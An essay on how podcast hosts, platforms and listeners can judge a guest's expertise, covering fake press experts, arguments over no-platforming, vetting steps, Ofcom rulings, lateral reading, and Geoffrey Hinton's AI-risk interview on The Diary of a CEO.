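### How one appearance leads to the next

A guest who has appeared on one show can mention it when approaching another. In its reply to the BBC, Flight Studio similarly cited its guests' earlier appearances as evidence that they were respectable. This was a fair criticism of the BBC, which may have been careless too, but weak evidence that the guests were right, because a broadcaster might have invited them to talk about something else or to answer criticism.

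An invented example shows how much a listener could overestimate a guest who has appeared twice. Suppose again that 40% of supposed experts are real, and that a careful host accepts 80% of the real ones and 40% of the false ones. An appearance on that host's show raises the chance that a guest is a real expert from 40% to 57%. If a second host makes an equally good and independent check, the chance rises to 73%. If the second host relies on the first host's check, it stays at 57%. If neither host checked anything, the chance stays at 40%, but listeners who assume that both did will believe it is 73%.

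Repetition can also make an opinion seem more common. In experiments that Kimberlee Weaver and colleagues published in 2007, people who heard one person repeat an opinion several times thought more of the group shared it than did people who heard it once. A listener who hears the chemist on five shows may think many scientists are worried about plastic.

### Experts who do not exist

Press Gazette, a British trade publication about journalism, has found people with many media appearances who seem to have been invented. It first drew attention to Barbara Santini, supposedly a young psychologist in London, who declined to share any credentials. For years, publications including *Vogue*, *Cosmopolitan* and *Metro* had printed her comments on subjects from friendship in old age to astral projection.

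Santini, whom the press quoted as a psychologist, does not exist, according to Waugh (2025) in *Journalists are adding extra checks to keep ahead of the fake experts*. A publicist working for a sex toys website and sellers of cannabis products supplied the comments by answering journalists' requests on services such as ResponseSource and Qwoted. A journalist who looked Santini up would have found quotes in many respectable publications, none of which had verified that the psychologist existed.

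There were many similar cases. Communicate magazine's *Fake experts expose trust risks for journalists and PRs* (January 2026) reports that Press Gazette had identified more than 50 apparently unverifiable experts, whom UK news outlets had cited over 1,000 times. The motive was often to make a company's website appear higher in search results. Press Gazette's *Named 50 experts and linked brands publishers should treat with caution* says that many of these experts had AI-generated portraits and comments that appeared to be written by AI.

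Waugh and Ponsford (2026), in *Faces of fakery*, tried to trace the experts quoted in 250 articles, 50 from each of five British newspapers, mostly published in 2025. They found 24 experts who did not exist, whom they couldn't trace, or whom the article had not named. That is about one for every ten articles, but it is not an estimate for the press in general, because they chose newspapers that had already published material from fake experts. Some of the experts they couldn't trace may also be real.

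In July 2026, Waugh's *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content* (2026) reported that three more widely published experts appeared not to exist. In September, Waugh's *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* (2026) described another, whom an art materials website had presented as its expert in residence.

It is much easier for an invented person to email a comment than to talk to a host for two hours, so podcasts have some protection against this kind of fraud. That protection is weaker in audio-only podcasts, since some of Hebbel-Seeger's participants thought the hosts of an AI-generated podcast were human. A more likely danger is a real guest who has built a reputation the same way, by answering journalists' requests on any subject. A host who sees that national newspapers have quoted the guest fifty times may treat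 each quotation as an endorsement.

### Is an invitation evidence that the guest is right?

Refusing a platform to people with bad ideas, usually called no-platforming, would prevent some of these harms. The name comes from a policy that the UK's National Union of Students adopted in the 1970s to keep the fascist National Front from speaking at universities. Philosophers have mainly discussed no-platforming at universities, and not all of their arguments apply equally well to podcasts.

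Neil Levy defends exclusion in some cases. In *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position* (2019), he distinguishes first-order evidence, which bears directly on whether a claim is true, from higher-order evidence, which bears on how someone came to believe it. Suppose two friends divide a restaurant bill and get £34 and £36. Both have seen the prices, which are the first-order evidence. Their disagreement is higher-order evidence that one of them has made a mistake, so each should be less confident.

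Levy argues that an invitation to speak is also higher-order evidence. The organiser has picked one person from many, which suggests that they are competent and sincere. The effect depends on how selective and prestigious the organiser is. Someone who climbs on a soapbox in a park gains no credibility, since nobody chose them. Levy says that uploading a film to YouTube adds no credibility either, but that being on Netflix added a little to *Root Cause*, a 2019 documentary that blamed root-canal treatment for cancer. An invitation from a university adds much more.

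According to Levy, an opponent's arguments can't cancel this evidence. A toxicologist might refute the chemist's figure of ten times too much, but the host would still have chosen the chemist out of everyone who might have talked about plastic. Information about the choice itself would cancel it, for example that the filter company had paid for the episode. Levy concludes that if an organiser already knows a speaker's view is false, the invitation will produce misleading evidence that is hard to undo. In his longer paper, *No-Platforming and Higher-Order Evidence, or Anti-Anti-No-Platforming* (2019), he calls this a powerful consideration in favour of excluding some speakers.

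Michael Veber, who opposes no-platforming at universities, thinks Levy exaggerates. He points out in *The Epistemology of No Platforming* (2021) that organisers often invite celebrities and pundits simply to fill the room. In 2002 a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invited Gene Ray, who called himself the wisest man on Earth, to explain his theory of the "Time Cube", apparently as a prank. Anyone who looks up the theory will stop taking the invitation as a sign that Ray is an expert. Veber adds that organisers can prevent the misunderstanding by explaining publicly why they invited someone.

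Both arguments apply in part to podcasts, which range from almost unselective to very selective. The main issue is whether listeners know which kind they are hearing. Guests gain little credibility from a show that openly collects eccentric theories, but much more from one that calls them leading experts and says it researches them thoroughly, even if the research is poor.

Veber's remedies work best for absurd guests. A listener who looks up the chemist will find a real professorship and bestseller, which confirm the good impression. A host could help by saying, "I've invited this guest because I think most toxicologists would disagree." But hosts who want people to keep listening have a reason to say the opposite, and a short clip on social media may leave the warning out.

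### Can a podcast borrow a university's standards?

In *No platforming*, Robert Simpson and Amia Srinivasan offer a different defence of exclusion, based on what universities are for. Universities can teach and do research well only if experts in each discipline decide whose work meets its standards. Academics constantly exclude people on these grounds, when they reject papers, fail students or appoint one candidate over another. Simpson and Srinivasan doubt that the harm a speaker might cause is a good basis for exclusion, because people who disagree about the speaker will usually disagree about the harm too.

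On this view, a university may refuse to host a Holocaust denier or an oil company's lobbyist who spreads false doubts about climate change, because both ignore the standards of the relevant discipline. It must not exclude a competent economist because students object to that economist's opposition to welfare programmes. The test is competence, and other economists accept that their colleague is competent even if most of them reject the conclusions.

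Simpson and Srinivasan accept that some cases are hard. Experts may disagree about whether a view is still open to debate, or one discipline may still discuss a question that another considers settled. They also say that the public square differs from a university, and that people there should tolerate cranks and paid lobbyists who don't harass anyone.

A podcast has no discipline of its own and no colleagues who can judge a guest's work, so it resembles the public square more than a seminar. The argument therefore gives outsiders no right to demand that a podcast drop a guest, but it doesn't oblige a host to invite anyone. Even the most prolific host leaves out nearly everyone who could have appeared, and declining to interview a flat-earther no more silences that person than failing to invite a chemist silences the chemist. It would be more serious for campaigners to force a cancellation,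 or for a company to remove the whole show.

A host could still apply the test of competence by asking whether specialists in the relevant field regard the guest as one of them. This would exclude the most obvious fake experts, but it is less decisive in the cases that worried the BBC, because Seyfried is a cancer researcher and Malhotra is a doctor. The chemist would pass easily if the host asked other chemists, but toxicologists might object to the chemist speaking on toxicology. A host would have to apply the test to each claim the guest planned to make, and would need to know those claims before the interview.

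### What exclusion might lose

Opponents of exclusion point out that outsiders are sometimes right when experts are wrong. In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a meteorologist, proposed that the continents had moved apart, and most geologists rejected the idea for about half a century. A rule against listening to people from other fields would have kept him out. Bartlett made a similar argument when he compared the reception of his guests' ideas with that of the suffragettes, Gandhi and Martin Luther King.

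Such examples show that exclusion can be a mistake, but not how often. There may be hundreds of rightly forgotten outsiders for every one like Wegener. Bartlett's examples are also a poor match for technical questions, because those campaigners mainly challenged moral and political arrangements, which laypeople can judge. Wegener put his case to other scientists, who could look for evidence. Novices could not have distinguished him from a crank, so a popular interview would have done little to settle the question, although it might have made some geologists curious.

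Uwe Peters and Nikolaj Nottelmann (2021) argue in *Weighing the costs* that excluding a speaker has costs even when the speaker is mistaken, because people learn to defend their beliefs better by facing someone who sincerely disagrees. They cite an experiment by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues in which 47 people discussed in groups how much compensation an injured person should receive. In each group, one member working for the researchers argued from a script for a higher sum than the others wanted. In some groups, the others knew this person had been told to play devil's advocate. Although the arguments were the same, people produced more thoughts on both sides of the question when they believed the dissent was sincere.

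Peters and Nottelmann also warn that the people who decide whom to exclude may be biased. A review of 51 studies with more than 18,000 participants found that people on both the left and the right judge the same information more favourably when it suits their politics. Hosts may be biased too, especially if they have invested in a guest's industry, but that is as much a reason to distrust their invitations as their refusals.

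The benefits of sincere dissent depend on someone being able to answer it. Veber thinks students could learn a lot from a flat-earther because finding the mistakes in the arguments takes knowledge. He describes how Lee McIntyre, a philosopher of science, found some of the arguments at a 2018 flat-earth conference quite hard to refute. Veber suggests inviting an expert to respond, and Peters and Nottelmann say that cranks can take over a lecture more easily than a classroom discussion with an expert present. A long interview with a non-specialist host is closer to the lecture. It mostly lacks the conditions that make dissent useful in a university, although the host could supply one of them by inviting a critic.

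In arguing against exclusion, Peters and Nottelmann set aside people who are known to manipulate their audiences, along with typical Holocaust deniers and climate change deniers, because they think few would object to excluding them. Their argument applies mainly to sincere, competent speakers with unpopular views. Both the chemist and the chemist's critics may well belong in that group.

### Does exclusion make people trust experts less?

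An excluded guest can claim to have been silenced for telling the truth. According to Veber, flat-earthers treat scientists' refusal to debate them as a sign that they are right. Peters and Nottelmann think that exclusion also feeds a suspicion that politics decides what academics believe, and so makes people less willing to accept sound research. Levy acknowledged the risk in reply to a reader, but said that including such guests is risky too. Creationists have sought debates with well-known scientists because taking part helps them, whether or not they win. He thought research could partly settle which risk is greater, and that the answer might vary from issue to issue.

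Xin (2026), in *Not up for debate*, notes that there is little evidence about the direct effects of no-platforming. Xin argues that much of the public may still be in doubt after the evidence has settled a question, and that a university may then do better to answer a false view than to refuse to discuss it. There can also be reasons to exclude a speaker when a question is still open, because a debate that stigmatises some people may discourage them from taking part. That concern matters more for debates about people's identities than for a dispute about plastic particles.

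A podcast's refusal to interview someone probably damages trust less than a university's refusal to host them. The public pays for many universities and expects them to be impartial, but few people expect a podcast host to interview everyone. Most refusals also go unnoticed because the host never books the guest. If a host publicly cancels an interview, however, the guest can talk about the cancellation on other shows. A host who has doubts would therefore do better to act on them before announcing the interview.

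### Refusing a guest or challenging one

A guest whom one host refuses can usually make the same claims on another show, so some people conclude that it is better to invite the guest and challenge the claims. Whether they are right depends on how many people would hear the guest in each case and how many would be convinced. This table uses invented numbers for a guest whose claim is false.

| What the host does | Listeners | Share convinced | People convinced |
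|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews the guest without a challenge | 1,000,000 | 20% | 200,000 |
| Interviews the guest with a well-prepared challenge | 1,000,000 | 10% | 100,000 |
| Refuses, and the guest goes to a smaller, friendlier show | 100,000 | 30% | 30,000 |

Here a well-prepared challenge prevents half the damage, but refusing the guest prevents more. Refusal would be worse than the challenge only if publicity about it brought the friendlier show more than about 333,000 listeners. The comparison also changes if most of the first host's audience would have heard the claim anyway, because a good challenge could then reduce the number of believers, which a refusal can't do.

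The 10% figure is the most doubtful, because it depends on the host being able to challenge the guest effectively. The probing experiments suggest that a vague follow-up question may even help the guest. A non-specialist host can improve the odds by bringing in a critic who knows the subject, or by saying how many specialists share a published objection. If the host can do neither, and has good reason to think the guest's main claim is false, it is probably better to interview someone else.

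## Which checks by hosts, platforms and listeners work?

Lessons in lateral reading, which means leaving a source to see what independent sources say about it, have made students better at judging websites. Searching without such training has made people more likely to believe false news. Researchers have tested few other checks to see whether they make people's judgments more accurate. Journalists and philosophers recommend many others, including most of what a host can do. There are good reasons to expect some of these to make audiences' beliefs more accurate, but nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

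### How can a host vet a guest?

A host who can't judge the guest's claims can still learn a lot about the guest. The steps below start with the exact question because it determines which specialists to ask, and those specialists can help with the later steps.

1. Match the guest's field to the exact question. The host lists the main claims the guest is likely to make and notes which field studies each one. For the chemist, that means chemistry for how bottles shed particles, and toxicology or epidemiology for whether the particles cause disease.
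2. Ask independent specialists about the guest and the claims. The host should choose these people, because the guest might suggest friends.
3. Look up past claims that people can now check, such as predictions and figures in old interviews.
4. Ask about money and affiliations, including investments, products, consulting work and who paid for the research.
5. Find out where most specialists stand, from recent reviews, surveys of experts and statements by scientific bodies.

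These steps draw on Goldman's five sources of evidence and Anderson's criteria. For his Reuters Institute paper *How to think about journalism in a world of experts* (2025), the Norwegian science journalist Jon Kåre Time asked researchers and reporters how much such criteria help in practice.

Hosts who skip the first step can accidentally create a false expert. According to Time, the philosopher Christoph Jäger calls people "unintended false authorities" when others take them for experts though they don't claim to be. The chemist might never have offered an opinion on cancer if the host hadn't asked for one.

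For the second step, the journalism scholar Zvi Reich told *Time* that journalists should keep a "shadow board" of specialists covering every subject they regularly report on, and consult it before deciding whether a story is worth doing. Kai Kupferschmidt, who writes about infectious diseases for *Science*, keeps talking to specialists until he stops hearing anything new. He has a degree in molecular biomedicine but says he still can't judge a leading virologist directly. Instead, he can find ten virologists whom others in the field respect and ask them about a claim one of them has made.

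Few podcast hosts have time for ten interviews, but most could email two or three toxicologists. Asking about the chemist's claims is probably better than asking about the chemist's character, since people may be reluctant to criticise a colleague in writing. The host could ask which claims most toxicologists would accept, which they would dispute, and who else to ask. The last question can lead to people the guest would not have suggested.

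The psychologist Philip Tetlock checked thousands of expert predictions about politics and economics and found that the average expert did about as well as random guessing. Famous experts tended to be less accurate, and those who explained everything with one big idea did worst. Tetlock thinks the press likes this last group because they tell clear, confident stories. A host who books the most compelling speaker may therefore be choosing a poor forecaster, which is why the third step is worth taking.

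If a guest has made predictions as percentages, a host can grade them with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the guest gave, written as a fraction, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a guest made ten predictions with 90% confidence and six came true. The guest's score is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 = 0.33, which is worse than saying 50% every time. If the guest had said 60% each time, the score would have been 0.24.

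Most guests have made too few precise predictions for this, and the chemist may have made none. The host can still look for the guest's past factual errors and check whether the guest corrected them. Time reports Michel Croce's suggestion that experts who go wrong often leave warning signs, such as earlier misleading statements or accusations of misconduct, and that journalists are better placed than the public to find them.

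The audience should hear about any interest found in the fourth step, preferably before the guest makes the claims it might affect. Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, sanctioned the BBC over a documentary that had not disclosed its narrator's family background (*Decision*, 2025). It ruled that this information might have been highly relevant to how viewers judged the narrator and what he told them.

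The fifth step can help even someone who can't follow the research. In 1999 Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, decided against giving the drug AZT to pregnant women with HIV, citing a large scientific literature on its dangers. The sociologist Harry Collins argues that anyone who could search a medical database could have seen that most of the critical papers were old and new ones had become very rare. Agreement also deserves more weight if it rests on several kinds of evidence and includes people from different backgrounds, which are two of the tests the philosopher Boaz Miller proposes.

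In 2020, Reich and two colleagues argued that journalists could sometimes use such methods to pick the right experts. He now thinks the methods work only haphazardly, because it takes greater expertise to evaluate an expert. That seems too pessimistic about the easy cases, since two emails and a call to the supposed university would have exposed many invented experts. In harder cases, vetting may show the host how to narrow the interview. The chemist could explain how bottles shed particles and leave the effects on the body to a toxicologist.

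### What can a non-specialist usefully ask?

Vanessa Schipani, a philosopher and former fact-checker, thinks journalists should spend more time asking scientists how they justify their claims. In her responsiveness model, people have good grounds to trust scientists who advise on policy if those scientists respond both to evidence and to the public's values. The scientists must be able to say why they reject an alternative explanation or give one harm more weight than another, but they don't have to change their minds.

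Some of the questions below come from Schipani's proposal, and the others follow the same idea. A host can learn something from the answers without knowing any toxicology.

| Question for the chemist | What the host can check |
|---|---|
| Which of these claims come from your own research? | Whether the chemist has published on them |
| How sure are you that the particles cause disease, as a percentage? | Whether the chemist sounds more certain later in the interview |
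| What result would change your mind? | Whether the answer describes a study that someone could do, and whether anyone is doing it |
| Who is the best-qualified person who disagrees, and what would they say? | Whether that person accepts the summary |
| How did you decide how much exposure is too much? | Whether the chemist separates the measurement from an opinion about acceptable risk |

The most useful question is probably who disagrees with the guest, because the answer gives the host somebody to contact. If the chemist names a toxicologist, and the toxicologist says the chemist's summary is fair, the audience learns something about the chemist's honesty as well as the dispute. The host has to ask the question before recording or allow time to add the reply afterwards.

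Open-minded answers are weak evidence of expertise if nobody checks them. The philosopher Keith Raymond Harris points out that charlatans often make a show of independence and open-mindedness, while real experts may refuse to argue with creationists. A guest who has done many interviews will also have a good reply ready for "What would change your mind?" Since follow-up questions can make people seem more honest whether or not they are, a host who asks all five questions without checking the answers could make a bad guest more convincing.

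Schipani offers her model as an alternative to relying on scientific consensus. Anderson advised laypeople to suspend judgment when there is no consensus, but Schipani replies that governments often have to act before scientists agree. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, researchers disagreed about whether masks worked, partly because they disagreed about how much evidence was enough. Some wanted randomised trials in real settings, while others accepted laboratory tests showing that masks stopped viral particles. The public would have learned more by asking why each side chose its standard of evidence than by counting the scientists on each side.

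She also hopes that campaigns that exaggerate disagreement will less easily mislead people who expect scientists to disagree. Time notes that this still needs testing. He describes a German study in which scientists gained credibility, especially among sceptical people, when they separated their findings from their political views and accepted that other views could be reasonable. In another study, speakers who acknowledged the other side made even people with firm opinions more open to what they said. Both results concern trust or persuasion, and a guest who is wrong could use the same style.

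### Do broadcasting rules help?

British broadcasters must protect their audiences from potentially harmful material. *Coronavirus and harm in broadcast content* (Woods, 2020) explains that Ofcom, the regulator, commissioned research and ranked the factors that make a health claim more harmful. The main factors are how vulnerable the audience is and how much authority the speaker has, and the absence of other views is secondary. Ofcom's *Section 2 Guidance Notes* say that a speaker with authority may be a popular presenter, a religious leader or "anyone presented as an expert".

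Under these rules, a generous introduction increases the broadcaster's responsibility. If the microplastics interview were on British television, calling the chemist a leading authority would give the broadcaster more reason to make sure viewers heard any serious objections.

Ofcom has acted against British broadcasters that left guests' claims unchallenged, including in a long interview. Mann (2020), in *Ofcom*, reports that the regulator sanctioned the owner of the local channel London Live over an 80-minute interview with the conspiracy theorist David Icke, whose claims about the coronavirus went largely unchallenged. In October 2022 the author Naomi Wolf compared the vaccine rollout to mass murder on GB News. RXTV's *GB News breaches broadcasting rules for second time* reports that Ofcom objected that nobody had scrutinised the evidence Wolf claimed to have. Jersey Evening Post's *Former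 GB News presenter loses High Court battle to quash Ofcom decisions* adds that the regulator received 422 complaints and ruled against the channel in May 2023.

Such rulings come too late for most of the original viewers, and they limit only some programmes. Ofcom doesn't regulate podcasts, and it has to weigh any harm against freedom of expression, as its *Decision* (2026) on vaccine claims by the religious broadcaster Loveworld explains. The rules may prevent more harm by making producers careful beforehand, but that is hard to measure.

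Preparation can also fail once a programme is live. In July 2025 a guest on Panjab Broadcasting Channel discussed ayurvedic medicine, a traditional Indian system. The channel told Ofcom that the guest had agreed in writing not to promote products or services. BizAsia's *Panjab Broadcasting Channel in breach with Ofcom for “harmful and commercial” content* reports that the guest nevertheless offered remote diagnoses and promoted unlicensed treatments for serious illnesses, while contact details for the guest's business appeared throughout the 52-minute programme. A podcast host who records in advance can cut such claims or add a correction.

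A case Ofcom decided in August 2026 shows how a programme can handle a dispute between specialists. The BBC's *Panorama* had examined the evidence against Lucy Letby, a former nurse convicted of murdering and attempting to murder babies. Blood tests from two of the babies showed very high insulin but little C-peptide, a substance the body produces along with its own insulin. The prosecution argued that someone had poisoned them with insulin. Geoffrey Chase, an engineering professor who wrote a report for Letby's defence, argued that the cause could be natural, because antibodies in premature babies can store insulin.

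Ofcom's *Complaint by Professor Geoffrey Chase about Panorama* (2026) describes a caption in the programme that gave Chase's field, mechanical engineering, and his role assisting the defence. The reporters also interviewed a professor of paediatric endocrinology who had worked for neither side and could think of no plausible natural explanation. They told Chase that nearly everyone they had asked found the results extraordinary. He replied that he wasn't saying the others were wrong, and that such results were unusual but possible.

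Chase complained that the programme had cut important qualifications from a 90-minute interview, including the role of infection and his explanation that "possible" meant a chance of at least 10%. He also said the phrase "Letby's expert" made him sound partisan. Ofcom compared the broadcast with the full recording and rejected the complaint. It found that he had repeatedly called the results unusual but possible, and that the captions, which also identified prosecution witnesses, gave viewers useful context. Ofcom did not rule on who was right about the science.

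The programme did several things a good host should do. But its caption may have led viewers to underrate the relevance of Chase's expertise, because he describes himself as a world leader in dosing insulin for premature babies. The programme did mention that he carries out biomedical research. Even if the edit was fair to its guest, it left out the 10% figure, which viewers needed because "possible" could mean one chance in ten or one in a million.

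### Labels and licences

YouTube has labelled videos from accredited health organisations since 2021, and it later let individual doctors and nurses apply. The label is a fairly good cue because someone has checked a qualification, but it describes only whoever runs the channel. It doesn't help viewers when a doctor is a guest on an entertainer's show, and if a doctor hosts the show, viewers may assume it covers the guests too.

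People can also misunderstand what a label means. In *Viblio* (Hughes, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 12 YouTube users explained how they decided which videos to trust. One mistook an information panel, which YouTube adds to videos on subjects that attract misinformation, for an endorsement of the video.

Hughes and colleagues then built a tool that lets any viewer attach sources to particular moments in a video. Another group of 12 people tried it for about 15 days, watching two or three videos a day and rating each video's credibility before and after seeing the sources. They found the tool useful, though some worried that people would add misleading sources. Their approval doesn't show that the tool made them more accurate, because a changed rating is an improvement only if it moves closer to the rating the video deserves.

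China has gone further than labelling. A code of conduct from June 2022 told livestream hosts to hold relevant qualifications for subjects such as medicine, law, finance and education, and in July 2023 the internet regulator told platforms to verify and display the qualifications of accounts that covered them. In October 2025 news outlets around the world reported that China had begun to require influencers to show qualifications before discussing these subjects, though much of this was already in the earlier rules. There seems to be no good public evidence on whether audiences have heard fewer false claims as a result.

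A rule like this could remove many people who fake expertise, but not qualified people who make unsupported claims, as some guests on *The Diary of a CEO* did. It could also silence a careful journalist who has no medical degree but reports accurately what toxicologists think. And it gives officials a way to remove critics, which is a serious drawback even if the average quality of advice improves.

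### Lateral reading

In lateral reading, people find out what others say about a source before they study a website or listen closely to a guest for signs of quality. Someone who hears the chemist could pause the episode, search for the chemist's name with "toxicologist" or "criticism", and open results from organisations unconnected with the book or the filter company. Within a few minutes they might learn which field the chemist works in and whether toxicologists have objected.

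Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites. The fact-checkers quickly opened new tabs to find out who was behind each site. Many of the historians and students stayed on the page, where a professional design or an official-looking name could mislead them. The fact-checkers reached better conclusions in much less time, even though the historians were highly trained readers.

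High school students can learn lateral reading. In a field experiment published in 2022, Wineburg and colleagues trained teachers in an urban American school district, who then taught the method in six 50-minute lessons as part of a government course. The researchers tested 499 students before and after the lessons, including a matched group who did not take them. Students who took the lessons improved significantly more at judging whether online material was credible.

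A short reminder can also help, though less reliably. Folco Panizza and colleagues ran two experiments in 2022 in which 5,387 people in total judged whether social media posts about science were valid. Some saw a pop-up advising them to check other websites and look past the first search results. It improved their accuracy only when they didn't know the source. Paying people for correct answers improved accuracy more generally, and combining the two worked best. A listener about to buy a filter has a similar reason to take care.

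These studies tested lateral reading on websites and short posts, so they don't show how well it works on a guest who makes fifty claims in two hours. Their tasks also had correct answers. When qualified toxicologists disagree, a listener who reads laterally may discover the disagreement but can't settle it.

### Can doing your own research make things worse?

Searching online can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In five experiments, Kevin Aslett and colleagues found that people who searched online to check false news stories became more likely to believe them. In one of the experiments, people who searched were 19% more likely to rate a false article as true.

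The harm was concentrated among people whose search engines returned poor sources. When few reliable sites have covered a false story, most of the results can be pages that repeat it. Searching for a headline's exact words is especially likely to find such pages. Someone who looks up the chemist's phrase "ten times too high" could likewise find mostly interviews with the chemist.

A listener can mistake repetition across websites for independent support, just as with repeated podcast appearances. A hypothetical listener who starts out 40% confident in a claim and doubles the odds for each of three websites that agree ends up 84% confident. If all three websites took the claim from the chemist's book, the listener should still be 40% confident.

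Searching may also make people overestimate what they themselves know. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported in 2015 that people who had looked up explanations online rated their ability to explain unrelated subjects more highly than people who had not searched. A listener who spends an evening reading about plastic might therefore feel better able to judge the toxicology without having learned much about it.

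The classroom experiments show that search can help people who know how to use it. The students learned to ask who was behind a source. People who are simply told to do their own research may search for the claim itself and find only repetitions of it. It also helps to look for the strongest critic and to ignore pages that depend on the guest. Listeners who find nothing independent should stay unsure.

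Time advises journalists to use their access to several leading experts before attempting their own research. Listeners rarely have that access, which is another reason for hosts to consult experts on their behalf.

### What listeners do in practice

Most people don't check very much. For *Navigating Credibility on TikTok*, Anter and Kümpel (2026) asked 46 German students aged 18 to 24 to log the political and health videos they saw on TikTok for a week in December 2024. The students sent in up to ten videos a day and later discussed some of them in interviews.

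The students didn't trust TikTok in general, but many accepted a video if it came from a known news organisation or from an expert who could show a title. They seldom expected such sources to provide evidence. Otherwise they relied mainly on what they already knew and on gut feeling, especially about health, where they felt confident in their own judgment. Many knew how to look things up elsewhere, but they did so only occasionally, some with search engines or chatbots. One said they often used TikTok on the bus or just after waking up and didn't feel like opening a website to read.

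When the students did check a video, they often looked only at the comments under it. A commenter may correct a mistake or link to a good source, but the host's fans probably write many of the comments on a popular show. The study relied on the students' descriptions of their own habits and didn't test whether they judged the videos correctly. All of them were at university, so other young people may check even less.

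*Shortcuts to trust* (Ross Arguedas, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2023) found similar habits in interviews and focus groups with 232 people in Brazil, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. When people didn't know a news source, they looked for numbers, photographs and agreement between websites. A search result seemed reliable to one British participant because it had "lots of figures". A Brazilian participant made the same mistake as in the invented example, saying that if three websites reported the same thing, it was true.

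The internet also changes which signs of trustworthiness people can use. They often have only a stranger's text to go on, and they may find false information about who is an expert as well as about the subject. Understandably, they look at how many others endorse the person and whether the person answers questions or simply expects to be believed. Endorsements are useful if they come from people with good reason to think the claims are true, but much less so if they come from customers or political allies. A salesperson may also answer every question, so willingness to answer is a good sign only if the expert is trying to help people find the truth.

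Few listeners will spend long checking a guest's claims, so hosts could make it easier by naming the most important study and the best-qualified critic during the interview and linking to both in the episode notes. Some listeners may never open the notes, so the host should also say on air which of the guest's claims other specialists dispute.

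## How does this play out when the guest speaks about AI risk?

Interviews about AI risk cover possible harms ranging from online fraud and lost jobs to human extinction. The gravest warnings concern superintelligence, AI that is much better than people at almost everything. Specialists disagree about how soon anyone will build it and whether people could control it. Few hosts can judge the arguments, and the guests they present as AI experts range from prize-winning inventors to self-taught writers.

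### What would an expert on AI risk know?

No single credential covers the subject, because a guest who talks about AI risk for two hours usually makes several kinds of claim.

| What the guest claims | Skill the claim calls for | Credential that could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Today's AI models learn in a certain way | Building and training models | A career in another part of computing |
| Developers can't make sure a model will do what they intend | Research on AI safety | Having built successful models |
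| Superintelligence will arrive within five years | Forecasting | Scientific prizes |
| AI will put most office workers out of a job | Economics | A senior post at an AI company |

AI risk is what Ballantyne calls a hybridized question, one that requires expertise from more than one field. Someone who has built successful models may never have studied how to control a much more capable one, and neither kind of work gives much practice at forecasting. Nearly every guest therefore has to make judgments about some part of the question that lies outside their expertise.

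Anderson's scale of expertise also gives odd results for guests who speak about AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the study of AI safety, has no degree, so the scale's formal criteria would put him among laypeople, on the lowest of its eight steps. A computer science professor who had never worked on AI would rank higher. The scale works best in fields that have had time to set up degrees and journals, and AI safety is still young.

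Many of the people with the most direct knowledge of AI also have money at stake. Engineers and executives at AI companies often own shares in them, and may gain from warnings as well as from reassurance, since a product that could threaten the world also sounds powerful. Critics of AI earn money from books and newsletters, and safety organisations depend on donors who take the danger seriously. Since nearly every guest has an interest, listeners can best allow for it by comparing guests whose interests differ.

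### Geoffrey Hinton on *The Diary of a CEO*

Geoffrey Hinton has about the strongest credentials a guest on this subject could have. He spent some 50 years developing neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. They became the basis of modern AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

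Steven Bartlett began his interview with Geoffrey Hinton by saying that people call Hinton the godfather of AI (transcript in The Singju Post, June 2025). Listeners can learn little about what Hinton knows from the nickname, but Bartlett asked how he got it. Hinton explained that few people had believed in neural networks, so the best students who did came to work with him. Listeners could look up the research and the students, some of whom went on to help create systems such as ChatGPT.

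Hinton said that nobody can estimate the probability that AI will replace humanity, and that his own figure of 10 to 20% was "just gut". He also described two positions he considers extreme. Yann LeCun, his former postdoctoral researcher, thinks people will always stay in control, while Yudkowsky is confident that superintelligence would kill everyone. A host would normally have to ask for this information, and some of the health guests whom the BBC criticised offered nothing like it.

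*Godfather of AI* (2025), The Diary Of A CEO's summary of the episode for listeners, says Hinton will explain why there is "a real 20% chance" of human extinction. It gives only the top of his range and omits his warning that the figure was a guess. Someone who read the summary but skipped the interview would think Hinton had calculated the risk.

Bartlett challenged Hinton more than he had challenged the health guests in the BBC's examples. He asked how Hinton could have failed to foresee the danger when he knew so much about neural networks. Hinton replied that the early networks were so primitive that worrying about them seemed silly, and admitted that other people had recognised the risk 20 years earlier. Bartlett also pointed out that many people had expected the atomic bomb to end the world, "but we're still here". Hinton answered that the bomb was good for only one thing, whereas AI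 is useful for so many that nobody will stop developing it. That might make AI harder to stop, but it doesn't explain why AI would be more likely to kill everyone.

Other claims went unchallenged. Hinton said that cyber attacks had increased about twelvefold between 2023 and 2024, probably because AI makes it easier to trick people into giving away their passwords. Bartlett asked him to explain this kind of attack, but did not ask where the figure came from. Hinton also said that companies are legally required to try to maximise profits, which is a disputed point of law and well outside his field.

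Over an hour and a half, the conversation also covered engineered viruses, elections, autonomous weapons, unemployment and the safety of Canadian banks. Hinton sometimes acknowledged the limits of his knowledge. When he suggested that somebody might be collecting American government data to corrupt elections, he said he had no reason except common sense to think so. But a listener impressed by what the Nobel laureate said about neural networks could easily give the same weight to his views on banking.

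The hardest claim to check came from Bartlett, who said a billionaire friend had told him over lunch that the head of a leading AI company privately expects a dystopian future and doesn't care about the harm. Hinton tried to guess which executive it was. Listeners heard the claim third-hand, without a name, in the middle of an interview with a distinguished scientist, much as they heard the chemist describe what toxicologists privately think.

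### What happened to the radiologists?

Listeners can also look up Hinton's past predictions. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), he told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training new radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do a better job within five years, or ten at most. Ten years later, radiologists are still in demand, and they earned an average of $571,000 in 2025.

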